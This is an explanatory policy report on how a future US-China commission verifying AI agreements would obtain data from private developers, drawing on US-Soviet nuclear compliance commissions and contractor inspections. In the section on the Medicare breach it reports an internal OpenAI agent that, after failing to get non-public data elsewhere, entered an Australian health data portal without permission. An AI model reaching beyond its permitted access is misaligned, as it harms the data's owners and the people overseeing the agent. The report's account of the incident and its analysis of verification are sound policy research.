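# Private AI developers' data and staff in state-to-state compliance commissions

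## What is a compliance commission, and why do private AI developers complicate it?

A compliance commission is a standing body in which the parties to an arms control agreement meet, usually in private, to exchange information and settle doubts about each other's conduct. It has no judges, and neither side can outvote the other. One delegation raises a concern, and the other explains, corrects or refuses to answer. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) created four such commissions between 1972 and 2010, all for nuclear missiles and bombers or for missile defences.

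No commission of this kind exists for artificial intelligence. If the United States and China, perhaps with a few other states, ever agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems, they would probably want one. Private companies would then hold most of the facts its delegates needed, a difficulty that the nuclear delegates faced only to a small extent.

### The four nuclear commissions

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles, provided for the Standing Consultative Commission. The United States and the Soviet Union also used it for the SALT I Interim Agreement, a temporary freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and the staff it thought necessary, in practice diplomats, military officers and intelligence specialists. The first US commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had earlier studied Soviet missiles at the CIA.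 The delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year and discussed ambiguous construction work, possible interference with satellites, and procedures for dismantling old launchers.

The commission's 1973 regulations provided that its proceedings "shall be conducted in private" and barred publication "except with the express consent of both Commissioners". This allowed a government to admit a mistake, or partly explain a secret installation, without doing so in front of the press and its own allies. But it also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a complaint had a good answer, a bad one or none.

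The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed each side to send inspectors to the other's territory. Its Special Verification Commission therefore had more to discuss than its predecessor, including how inspections should run and what equipment inspectors could use, as well as compliance. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also took part. The commission met as late as 2017, when the main dispute concerned a Russian cruise missile that the United States said broke the range limit. Russia denied this, the commission never settled the dispute, and the treaty ended in 2019.

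START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, cut long-range nuclear forces and required a large exchange of data about individual missiles, bombers and bases. Diplomats and defence officials on its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission dealt with the resulting practical questions, such as whether the covers Russia placed over warheads during an inspection stopped inspectors from counting them. New START replaced that treaty in 2011, and its Bilateral Consultative Commission did similar work. Russia complained there that it could not confirm that the United States had converted some submarine launchers and bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. After a session, the State Department typically published a few lines giving the dates and noting that the delegations had discussed practical questions of implementation. The commission last met in 2021.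 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026.

### One question, from doubt to answer

The procedure worked in one early case. In 1973 US intelligence noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile bases. If the silos were meant for missiles, they violated the Interim Agreement, which banned new silo launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States raised the matter with the Soviet side, which answered that the silos were hardened control posts from which crews would launch the missiles in nearby silos.

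That answer proved nothing by itself, because a government hiding new launchers would have said the same. But it was specific enough to check, since a control post and a missile silo need different equipment and US analysts could look for the difference as the work continued. The two sides discussed the subject again in 1975 and 1976. Early in 1977, after receiving more intelligence, the United States closed the discussion, satisfied that the silos were for launch control. The Carter administration reported this to Congress in 1978.

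American intelligence raised the doubt about the silos. The Soviet government, which had designed, built and staffed them, provided the explanation, and American intelligence then confirmed it. Neither delegation needed permission to speak from anyone outside its own state.

The procedure could also fail for years, because a commission gives a government a place to answer complaints but can't make it answer honestly. From 1983 the United States complained about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, whose position and direction broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet delegates maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet foreign minister didn't admit the violation until 1989.

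### What changes when companies hold the facts

In this report, a *developer* is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Compute* means the chips and data centres that AI needs, or the amount of calculation they perform. A *training run* is one continuous computation that produces a model or trains an existing one further. Engineers measure its size in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic. The run produces the *model weights*, the numbers that the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A *declaration* is a formal statement of facts that an agreement requires from a party, such as the number of missiles at a base.

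Now suppose that an AI agreement obliged each party to declare every training run above a certain size, and that Chinese satellites picked out a large new data centre in Texas that matched nothing in the American declaration. The Chinese delegation asks about it. Satellite pictures may show the buildings, the cooling plant and the power lines, but they do not show whether the chips inside spent the summer training one enormous model or answering customers' questions. The records that would settle this belong to the developer, or to the company that rents it the machines. The US commissioner would have to get the answer from them, decide whether to believe it, and then vouch for it to a foreign government. (Private contractors did run some of the missile plants that the INF Treaty and START opened to inspectors, but they were making weapons for the state.)

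Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the coming US-China talks, calls AI the first technology of such importance to be developed from the start by private firms rather than governments. That history is debatable, but private firms' control of AI today is harder to dispute. This control creates four problems, which are best treated separately because solving one may do nothing for the others or may make them worse.

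Defence ministries held missile data in their own files, but AI developers keep training records on company servers, so a government needs some legal power or bargain to get them. In the United States, the arrangements have so far been voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, works by agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Asia Society's analysis stresses that CAISI neither licenses models nor controls their release. The government must also be able to understand the data. The same analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the officials who know how to evaluate a model mostly lack the authority to demand anything, and those with authority mostly lack the knowledge. A delegation without that knowledge could end up reading out a company's answer without being able to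 tell whether it was true.

A government that has a firm's data may not be free to pass it on to a treaty partner. The firm may have shared the data on the understanding that it would stay with its own government, and the law may protect that understanding. The treaty partner, however, would want enough detail to check the government's claim. The government would then have to negotiate, both abroad and at home, how much detail the partner gets and whether the data comes with the company's name attached or as part of a national total.

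Private developers also complicate the choice of delegates. Officials could explain a missile silo because their colleagues had built it, but few officials have ever managed a large training run, so a delegation might need the company's engineers to help answer technical questions. Those engineers would owe a duty to their employer as well as to the delegation, and they would be talking to the other side's engineers, whose employers compete with theirs. Company chiefs have already travelled to US-China summits, but they went as business leaders, not to answer another government's questions about compliance. Fudan University scholars noted that press lists of the executives accompanying President Trump to Beijing in May 2026 included Tim Cook of Apple and Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer.

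Finally, information given to the commission may leak, and the 1973 privacy rule covers only part of that danger. The rule kept proceedings from the public, but the other government was meant to hear everything. That was tolerable with missiles because the Soviet Union was not competing with American missile makers for customers. With AI, the other government may have its own national developers to help, and a detail about how a rival trains its models could save those developers months. A leak to a domestic competitor would also hurt a firm. Paul Triolo, who works on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that even a simple channel for reporting AI accidents would last only if both sides protected sensitive information well.

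Triolo's other remarks to VOA suggest that the problem of getting data from developers will arise with a hotline for serious incidents, well before anything like arms control. Before the two governments can warn each other about such incidents, he argued, each needs a domestic system that makes its large AI companies report them, and then the two must agree on a threshold for telling the other side. His example of a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, getting into websites without permission. According to Australia, an OpenAI agent had already breached a government health data portal. In a case like that, the portal's operator can see the intrusion, but the developer holds most of the record of what the agent was told to do and what it did.

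### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's analysis, a White House technology official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Later that year, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society attributes this to staffing by generalists who lacked technical capacity and authority over models. That may be right, though a new president with other priorities could have ended even a better-staffed dialogue.

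Talks resumed in 2026 as a result of trade negotiations. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal at that meeting for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. (The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" or SI, so the dialogue appears in American documents as an SI Dialogue.) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it remained unclear which incidents would qualify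 for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel to report serious incidents. Exchanging testing methods is useful, and it is about the least intrusive exchange two governments could make, because a method need not reveal any company's results. Less than a week later, the channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited sources who had told Reuters that communication so far ran mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

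The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in it, and Washington had not yet published its own version. Trump told reporters that some minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but when they asked what minimal meant, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Bessent announced the most concrete result on television the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that a human must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. A compliance commission would have trouble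 with such an undertaking because the parties would first have to agree on what they had promised.

Little had changed by early December. The presidents were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described a series of meetings between the two militaries in November on crisis communication and safety at sea, but not a session of the AI dialogue. Bessent leads the US delegation on AI, and He Lifeng was his counterpart in the September talks, but no fuller list of either delegation's members had surfaced. It was still fair to ask who would sit at each end of the hotline, as the investor Stephen Wu had done before Shenzhen in a comment that appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

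The two governments therefore have only a dialogue. Neither has committed to declaring anything about its developers, their compute or their training runs, or agreed to let the other verify anything. In the same Straits Times report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The nearest thing to a commission on paper comes from Godek and Elmgren at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* they propose a standing body with a coordinating group and several subgroups, which the governments would introduce in phases. It would have four functions:

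- working out shared definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- exchanging information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in attending. The maritime talks partly support this, since they have lasted for decades and the working group met in Shanghai in November 2026. But a regular timetable did not stop China from cancelling them in 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited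 Taiwan, when the two militaries most needed to talk. The talks did not resume until 2024.

Godek and Elmgren's proposal would include industry representatives in the subgroups, alongside technical officials and cybersecurity specialists, whereas the rules of the nuclear commissions reserved no place for companies. Their body would have no treaty limits to enforce, but its review of an incident would resemble the Standing Consultative Commission's handling of the Soviet silos. One side would report something alarming, and the other would try to show that it was not an attack. If a company's AI agent caused the incident, the government explaining it would need that company's records to support its explanation.

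## What data would an AI commission need, and who holds it?

The facts the commission would need depend on what the parties promised. If they capped the number of AI chips in each country, an inventory of hardware would give the delegates most of what they needed. If they required safety tests before a model's release, the delegates would need facts about the model itself, which developers guard far more closely than facts about hardware.

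*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a complete treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit for AI hardware. These limits are strict enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the paper's estimate.

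*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only four set a limit on training runs. Those limits varied a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The limit determines how many firms have to report, but has little effect on the kind of information they would report.

The table covers four rules that a treaty might contain. The sensitivity ratings are rough estimates of how much a competing developer could gain from each fact.

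| Rule | Fact needed | Who holds it | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on national compute | Number and type of chips, and who owns them | Chip makers, data centre operators, cloud providers | Low to medium |
| | Location and power supply of each site | Data centre operators, electricity companies | Low |
| Size limit on training runs | Chips assigned to a run, and for how long | Developer; cloud provider if the developer rents | Medium |
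| | How efficiently the chips worked | Developer; sometimes the cloud provider | High |
| | Model design, training data and code | Developer | Very high |
| Required safety tests | Test results | Developer, outside evaluator | Medium to high |
| | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Developer | Very high if it involves the weights |
| | Test questions | Whoever wrote them, often an outside evaluator | Low for rivals, but a developer could train its model to pass |
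| Incident notice | An agent's instructions and the log of its actions | Developer | High |
| | Traces in the affected system | Operator of that system | Low for rivals, though they may expose security flaws |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider facts about who owns compute less sensitive than facts about how it is used, because records of use can contain weights and algorithms that a rival could use immediately. An adversary could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that risk.

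### Four ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The verifier has to check that a party's declared uses of compute were accurate and within the rules, and that the party left no large use out. Each task splits in two, which gives a cheat four options. Suppose that the treaty limit is 10^26 FLOP and that every run must pass a safety test:

- A developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and declares 9 × 10^25. To catch this, the verifier needs evidence of the run itself, such as records that allow someone to repeat part of it.
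- A developer declares a run accurately but skips the test, hoping that nobody will notice. Here the verifier needs the test results and a way to tie them to the right model.
- An operator declares a data centre but not everything its chips did. The verifier then needs records for the whole site, including jobs for customers who have nothing to do with the treaty.
- A government or firm uses a data centre that it never declared. An honest developer's files are no help with this, so the verifier has to turn to chip sales, electricity records, satellites, intelligence and informants.

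Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part, because a rational cheater would choose the least risky way to cheat. Perfect records from every known developer would not make up for losing track of a large shipment of chips.

The parties' declarations would include model weights, training data, usage data and training code. A developer is unlikely to give all that willingly to its own government, let alone to China. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the parties submit it only through technology that checks the data without revealing it, but they admit that engineers have yet to build much of that technology or seriously test it against attacks. They also limit the scheme to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This exempts universities and small firms, but it may miss someone who misuses a powerful model on a small scale.

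Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, organise the problem around three policy goals. One is to locate AI compute. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. They want a register of chips, owners and locations, which inspectors could check by counting a sample.

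Another goal is to show that known compute is not being used for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which operators log their jobs and a verifier confirms enough of them that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden run. Some of the records needed to confirm these jobs are trade secrets.

Their remaining goal is to confirm that model evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can or will do, are genuine. The verifier must know that the evaluator tested the right model, and the two sides must be able to keep the weights and the test questions from each other. The first requirement is hard to meet because developers often change a model between the outside test and its release. An evaluator such as CAISI can vouch for the version it tested, but it may have to take the developer's word that customers received the same one.

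Neither framework explains how a government would get these facts from an unwilling company. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already play a major part in AI development, and Baker and colleagues assume that a government could constrain the firms on its territory. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude legal and commercial obstacles from their analysis.

### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, so a government can ask those providers for data too. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulate AI, sorted the relevant data by whether providers already collected it.

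Cloud providers all know which hardware a customer rents and for how many hours, because they charge for it. The study found that customers would find it very hard to falsify these billing records. Providers also monitor electricity use and the traffic between machines to keep the equipment running, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise its work from these measurements, though this would probably slow its training. But providers normally can't inspect a customer's code, training data or settings, because they design their services to prevent such access. The study relied on published privacy policies and interviews from 2024 or earlier, so practice may have changed.

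Even billing data would expose some lies. If a developer claimed to have trained only several small models, but its cloud provider's records showed tens of thousands of closely connected chips running continuously for three months, the commission would have good reason to question the claim. A developer could defeat this check by dividing its work among several providers, unless someone combined their records. The check also adds little where the developer owns the machines. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so a government would have no separate provider to check Google's account against.

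### The arithmetic of one training run

The size of a training run comes from multiplying four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, working at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

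100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Peak speed is public. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, which is close enough to 10^15.

A government could learn a good deal from sales about how many chips there are and who bought them, but it would have more trouble finding out where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for the largest sites.

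Electricity use can help locate this cluster. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, so the cluster would draw roughly 100, and the local electricity company would be very unlikely to miss it. Satellites can usually detect the cooling equipment at sites above 10 megawatts. Below that size, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images missed all four in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident about detecting sites that someone has tried to hide, and they don't rule out a secret cluster as large as this one.

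Electricity records would also show when the site was busy, which would limit how long the training run could have been. Like satellite pictures, they would not show what the chips were working on, so 90 busy days could mean one large model or five smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could make training look like ordinary use by slowing it by perhaps 20%, a delay that a determined government could easily accept.

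Utilisation would be the hardest input for outsiders to learn. The 40% used here is an assumption, and Scher and colleagues assumed 50% when they estimated training costs. The run would total 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to work out how to estimate the best utilisation the chips could reach, even when they have a description of the job and the cluster.

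Often the commission could manage without it. At 100% utilisation, which no real run achieves, the cluster would perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Under a limit of 10^27, the chip count and the dates would therefore clear the developer with no help from its engineers. Under a limit of 10^25 they would convict it, provided that the chips really did train one model, because the cluster would pass that limit at less than 2% utilisation. The secret figure matters only when the limit falls near the true total. (There is a catch. Chips like the H100 run about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, which would raise the ceiling above 10^27, so the government would need to know the format too.)

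Honest firms could report training compute differently, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP for a run in which its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The treaty would have to specify whether repeated calculations count.

Compute accounting also depends on utilisation. The cluster has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 69 million of them. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the operator would have to account for the other 147 million, just over two-thirds of the total, to show that it had no room for a larger run. If the firm's engineers could in fact reach 50%, a forbidden run would fit into 56 million chip-hours. The operator would then have to account for nearly three-quarters of the total, and a verifier who had assumed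 40% would stop checking too soon.

### What a rival could work out from the total

A few years ago, the total training compute would have given a competitor a fair idea of the model's size. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute got the best model by using about 20 tokens per parameter. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it.

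Under that rule, the total FLOP is about 6 × 20 = 120 times the square of the number of parameters. A rival who saw 3 × 10^26 FLOP declared for an unreleased model could divide by 120 and take the square root to estimate that the model has about 1.6 trillion parameters. Multiplying by 20 gives about 32 trillion training tokens. Both estimates would be useful to a competitor.

The Chinchilla rule is a poor way to estimate newer models' parameter counts from their training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. From those figures, the rule predicts roughly 180 billion parameters for DeepSeek-R1 and 200 billion for gpt-oss-120B. Their developers report 671 billion and 117 billion, respectively.

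The DeepSeek and OpenAI models both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token: about 37 billion parameters in DeepSeek's and 5 billion in OpenAI's. Total training compute can help an inspector estimate the size of that part, but reveals very little about the rest of the model. Developers also train models on far more data than the rule recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run for customers. With 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the 3 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model of about 500 billion parameters instead of 1.6 trillion. Developers now also use a good deal of compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers and doesn't follow the rule. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, so a compute total under their treaty could combine it with training that the rule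 does cover.

The total is still sensitive because it would show a rival how much its competitor was willing to spend. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion. The rival could also use the date of the run to guess roughly when a new model might appear.

The bigger risk comes from declaring several figures together. A rival who knew the number and type of chips, the length of the run and the total FLOP could calculate the 40% utilisation. Developers put a lot of engineering into raising that number, and a competitor at 30% would learn that it could do much better. To avoid this, a government could declare a range for the run, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, or only a national total.

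### The Medicare breach: a firm that knew first

The rules so far concern activities that a developer plans. When an incident occurs, a government may not know to ask about it. For almost three months in 2026, the Australian government did not know that the OpenAI agent had breached its health data portal, a website with statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had told an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then got into the Medicare portal. This happened early on 19 June Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California.

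OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing a very large number of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

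Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the intrusion to the email. Roughly 55 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. On 16 September, the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases, but did not mention Medicare. Under the framework, OpenAI uses a slower process to publish cases that affect a third party.

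OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quoted him as saying the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, so the company did not yet know how many there had been.

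Services Australia had its own evidence in its server logs, but its staff had no reason to check them until OpenAI's email. They then searched the logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had left out. The logs could not show what the agent had been trying to do, so Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI to find out.

If a treaty had required notice within three days, its drafters would have had to decide when the three days began. If they began with the intrusion, OpenAI could not have complied, because it didn't yet know about the intrusion. If they began with OpenAI's discovery, its message was at least 26 days late, and even a message sent on time would have reached Australia about eight weeks after the breach. If they began only when the developer's own government found out, the developer could postpone the deadline by saying nothing, unless its national law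 required it to report.

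## Did US-Soviet arms control ever reach private companies?

Both the INF Treaty and START gave Soviet inspectors rights at private American companies' plants. The missiles belonged to governments, but private companies built the American ones.

In early July 1988, a month after the INF Treaty took effect, 70 Soviet inspectors took up positions at six sites in the western United States. Most of the sites were military bases, but the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) also listed a General Dynamics plant in San Diego. The largest team, 22 men, went to a rocket plant at Magna, Utah. Soviet and later Russian inspectors stayed there for 13 years.

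### Thirteen years at the gate

The Hercules Corporation had made motors at Magna for the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty banned. It stopped in June 1987, six months before the two governments signed. The United States offered the plant for inspection mainly for the sake of symmetry, as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains. (This is a chapter from the official history of the On-Site Inspection Agency, or OSIA, which the Pentagon set up in 1988 to run inspections abroad and escort Soviet inspectors at home.)

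The American negotiators were worried about a missile factory in Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar railway cars, so the United States wanted inspectors at the factory gate to make sure that no SS-20 left disguised as an SS-25. In return, it had to allow Soviet inspectors at the gate of an American plant. Hercules therefore had foreign officers outside its plant largely because of what a Soviet factory was making. If the Soviet Union had stopped assembling missiles this similar to the SS-20 for 12 consecutive months after the treaty's second year, both sides would have lost the right to keep inspectors at the gates.

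The treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors at Magna around the clock for up to 13 years. They could not enter the plant, but they could patrol the fence, watch every vehicle leave, and stop, weigh and measure the large ones. The United States had to declare any departing vehicle big enough to hold the first stage of a Pershing II. The inspectors then used a tape and a fixed measuring rod to check whether the cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the dimensions of that stage. In December 1989 the two governments lowered the length threshold to 3.25 metres. The treaty also permitted X-ray equipment at the gate, but the Soviet Union chose not to install it in Utah.

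Hercules had to make many changes before the inspectors came. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, OSIA and the company put a two-mile fence, nine feet high, around 185 acres and built a single road for all vehicles that could carry a banned missile or its longest stage. All employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and on security precautions. Meanwhile, the plant kept making rocket motors, with 400 to 500 vehicles passing through each week. The history mentions a "difficult start" with the company, after which OSIA's director praised its cooperation.

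The plant changed owners while the inspectors were there, and by the time they left in May 2001 it belonged to Alliant Techsystems. Deseret News' *Work done — Russian inspectors to go home* reports that the company's spokesman declined to comment on their departure.

START gave the Soviet Union a similar right at Promontory, Utah, where the Thiokol Corporation assembled the first stage of the Peacekeeper, a long-range missile. Up to 30 monitors could have watched the exits, but neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever sent them. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* dates the end of the right to April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that Peacekeeper production had stopped. Inspectors could also check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles at other companies' "suspect sites". The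 Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States* lists an Aerojet plant in Sacramento and the Magna plant as such sites.

### Keeping the contractors' secrets

At Magna, the plant wall gave Hercules most of its protection. Inspectors could only measure large cargo at the gate, so they learned little about how Hercules mixed its fuel or ran its production line. OSIA escorts also watched the inspectors and confirmed their measurements. OSIA's director told the local press that the escorts were there "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

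The escorts also mattered outside the plant. The inspectors lived in a nearby suburb and could at first travel within 31 miles of it. Deseret News reported that Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah had worried about other defence companies in that area, which had no part in the treaty but might interest the inspectors.

When START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the inspected side could cover them (shrouding) to hide their design. These inspections took place at military bases rather than at contractors' plants, and they caused arguments. After Russian inspectors complained about the covers on the Minuteman III, American escorts loosened them so the soft material hung over each warhead. The inspectors could then judge the warheads' approximate size and shape and see that no cover hung over empty space. In a 1997 statement to the START commission, included in the State Department's *START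 Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002), the United States maintained that the inspectors could now confirm that the missile carried no more than three warheads.

Hercules had prepared for its inspectors in a few hectic months. In 1990 the Pentagon created a permanent service for such preparations, the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP). OSIA led it, and the abstract of *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996) lists the Energy and Commerce departments, the CIA and the FBI among the program's members.

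*DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009), a US Department of Defense instruction to its own offices, describes the help available to companies expecting treaty inspectors. Defence contractors could ask for advice and a visit from an assistance team, which might include counterintelligence staff. Analysts would study what a particular inspection could expose. Companies without defence work could also get help if they asked and officials agreed, though they might have to pay for it.

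Contractors received this help but had no say in running the programme, because only federal officers and employees could sit on its coordination group. The instruction also required officials to ensure that their contacts with outsiders did not compromise American positions in ongoing negotiations. Officials might therefore have had to withhold some of what a contractor wanted to know about a future inspection.

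### Who spoke for the companies?

Questions about Magna reached the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission, which began meeting in June 1988. The Federation of American Scientists history lists the inspections at Magna and Votkinsk among the commission's main topics for the first 18 months. Problems at a site went to the two governments and then to the delegations in Geneva.

In December 1989 the American and Soviet ambassadors signed a Memorandum of Agreement that regulated the daily business of a private company. Among other things, it covered the number of exits at the company's monitored plant, the procedure for every vehicle leaving, and how the plant had to present missile stages for measurement.

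Federal officials seem to have spoken for Hercules throughout. In the first weeks at Magna, the Soviet team leader, Colonel Anatoly Samarin, met daily with OSIA's local commander and its senior technical manager. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* says OSIA coordinated answers to Soviet questions with other government departments. Two American colonels had handled the subject at the technical talks that spring.

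The Soviet side involved its factory managers. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* records that Vladimir Sadovnikov, who ran the Votkinsk production association, flew to Utah in February 1988 to discuss preparations. At Votkinsk, one official represented both the factory and the Ministry of Defence Industry in meetings with the Americans. This was easier for the Soviet Union because its factory managers already worked for the state.

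Neither the OSIA history nor the State Department's published START statements mention a company employee at a commission session or a company's complaint on the agenda. Either could still have happened, since the commissions met in private. The United States could also have included a complaint from Hercules in its position at Geneva without naming the company.

Facts about contractors' products reached the START commission. The State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements* includes a 1996 statement that gives the length of the Peacekeeper's first stage without its nozzle as 7.4 metres and provides for a photograph of it. Thiokol assembled this stage, but government delegates initialled the document. Under another statement, the United States had to give the manufacturer's name and the model of the equipment it wanted to use at Votkinsk.

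The American delegation could also disclose faults. In May 1996 it told the commission that the Air Force had to modify some covers on the B-1B bomber because of recently discovered "engineering design deficiencies". The covers closed off the points where the bomber could carry missiles, so inspectors would notice the change. The delegation did not name any company. An AI developer would probably want warning before its government told a foreign delegation about a design fault in its model, particularly if customers were already using the model.

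### Hughes employees at Votkinsk

Before the Senate approved the INF Treaty, Hatch predicted that the Soviet Union would send trained intelligence agents as inspectors while the United States sent hired technicians. He was right about the technicians. In June 1988, Hughes Technical Services Company, a subsidiary of the defense contractor Hughes Aircraft, won a $1.8 million contract to operate and maintain the American inspection post at Votkinsk.

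The contract allowed Hughes to fill up to 23 of the 30 American places. The Pentagon task force that recommended contractors wanted to keep OSIA small, and the post at Votkinsk needed people who would live there for long periods. The first Hughes employees arrived in mid-August, and all 23 were there within a month. They included civil engineers, electronics technicians, Russian linguists, data specialists, physician assistants and chefs.

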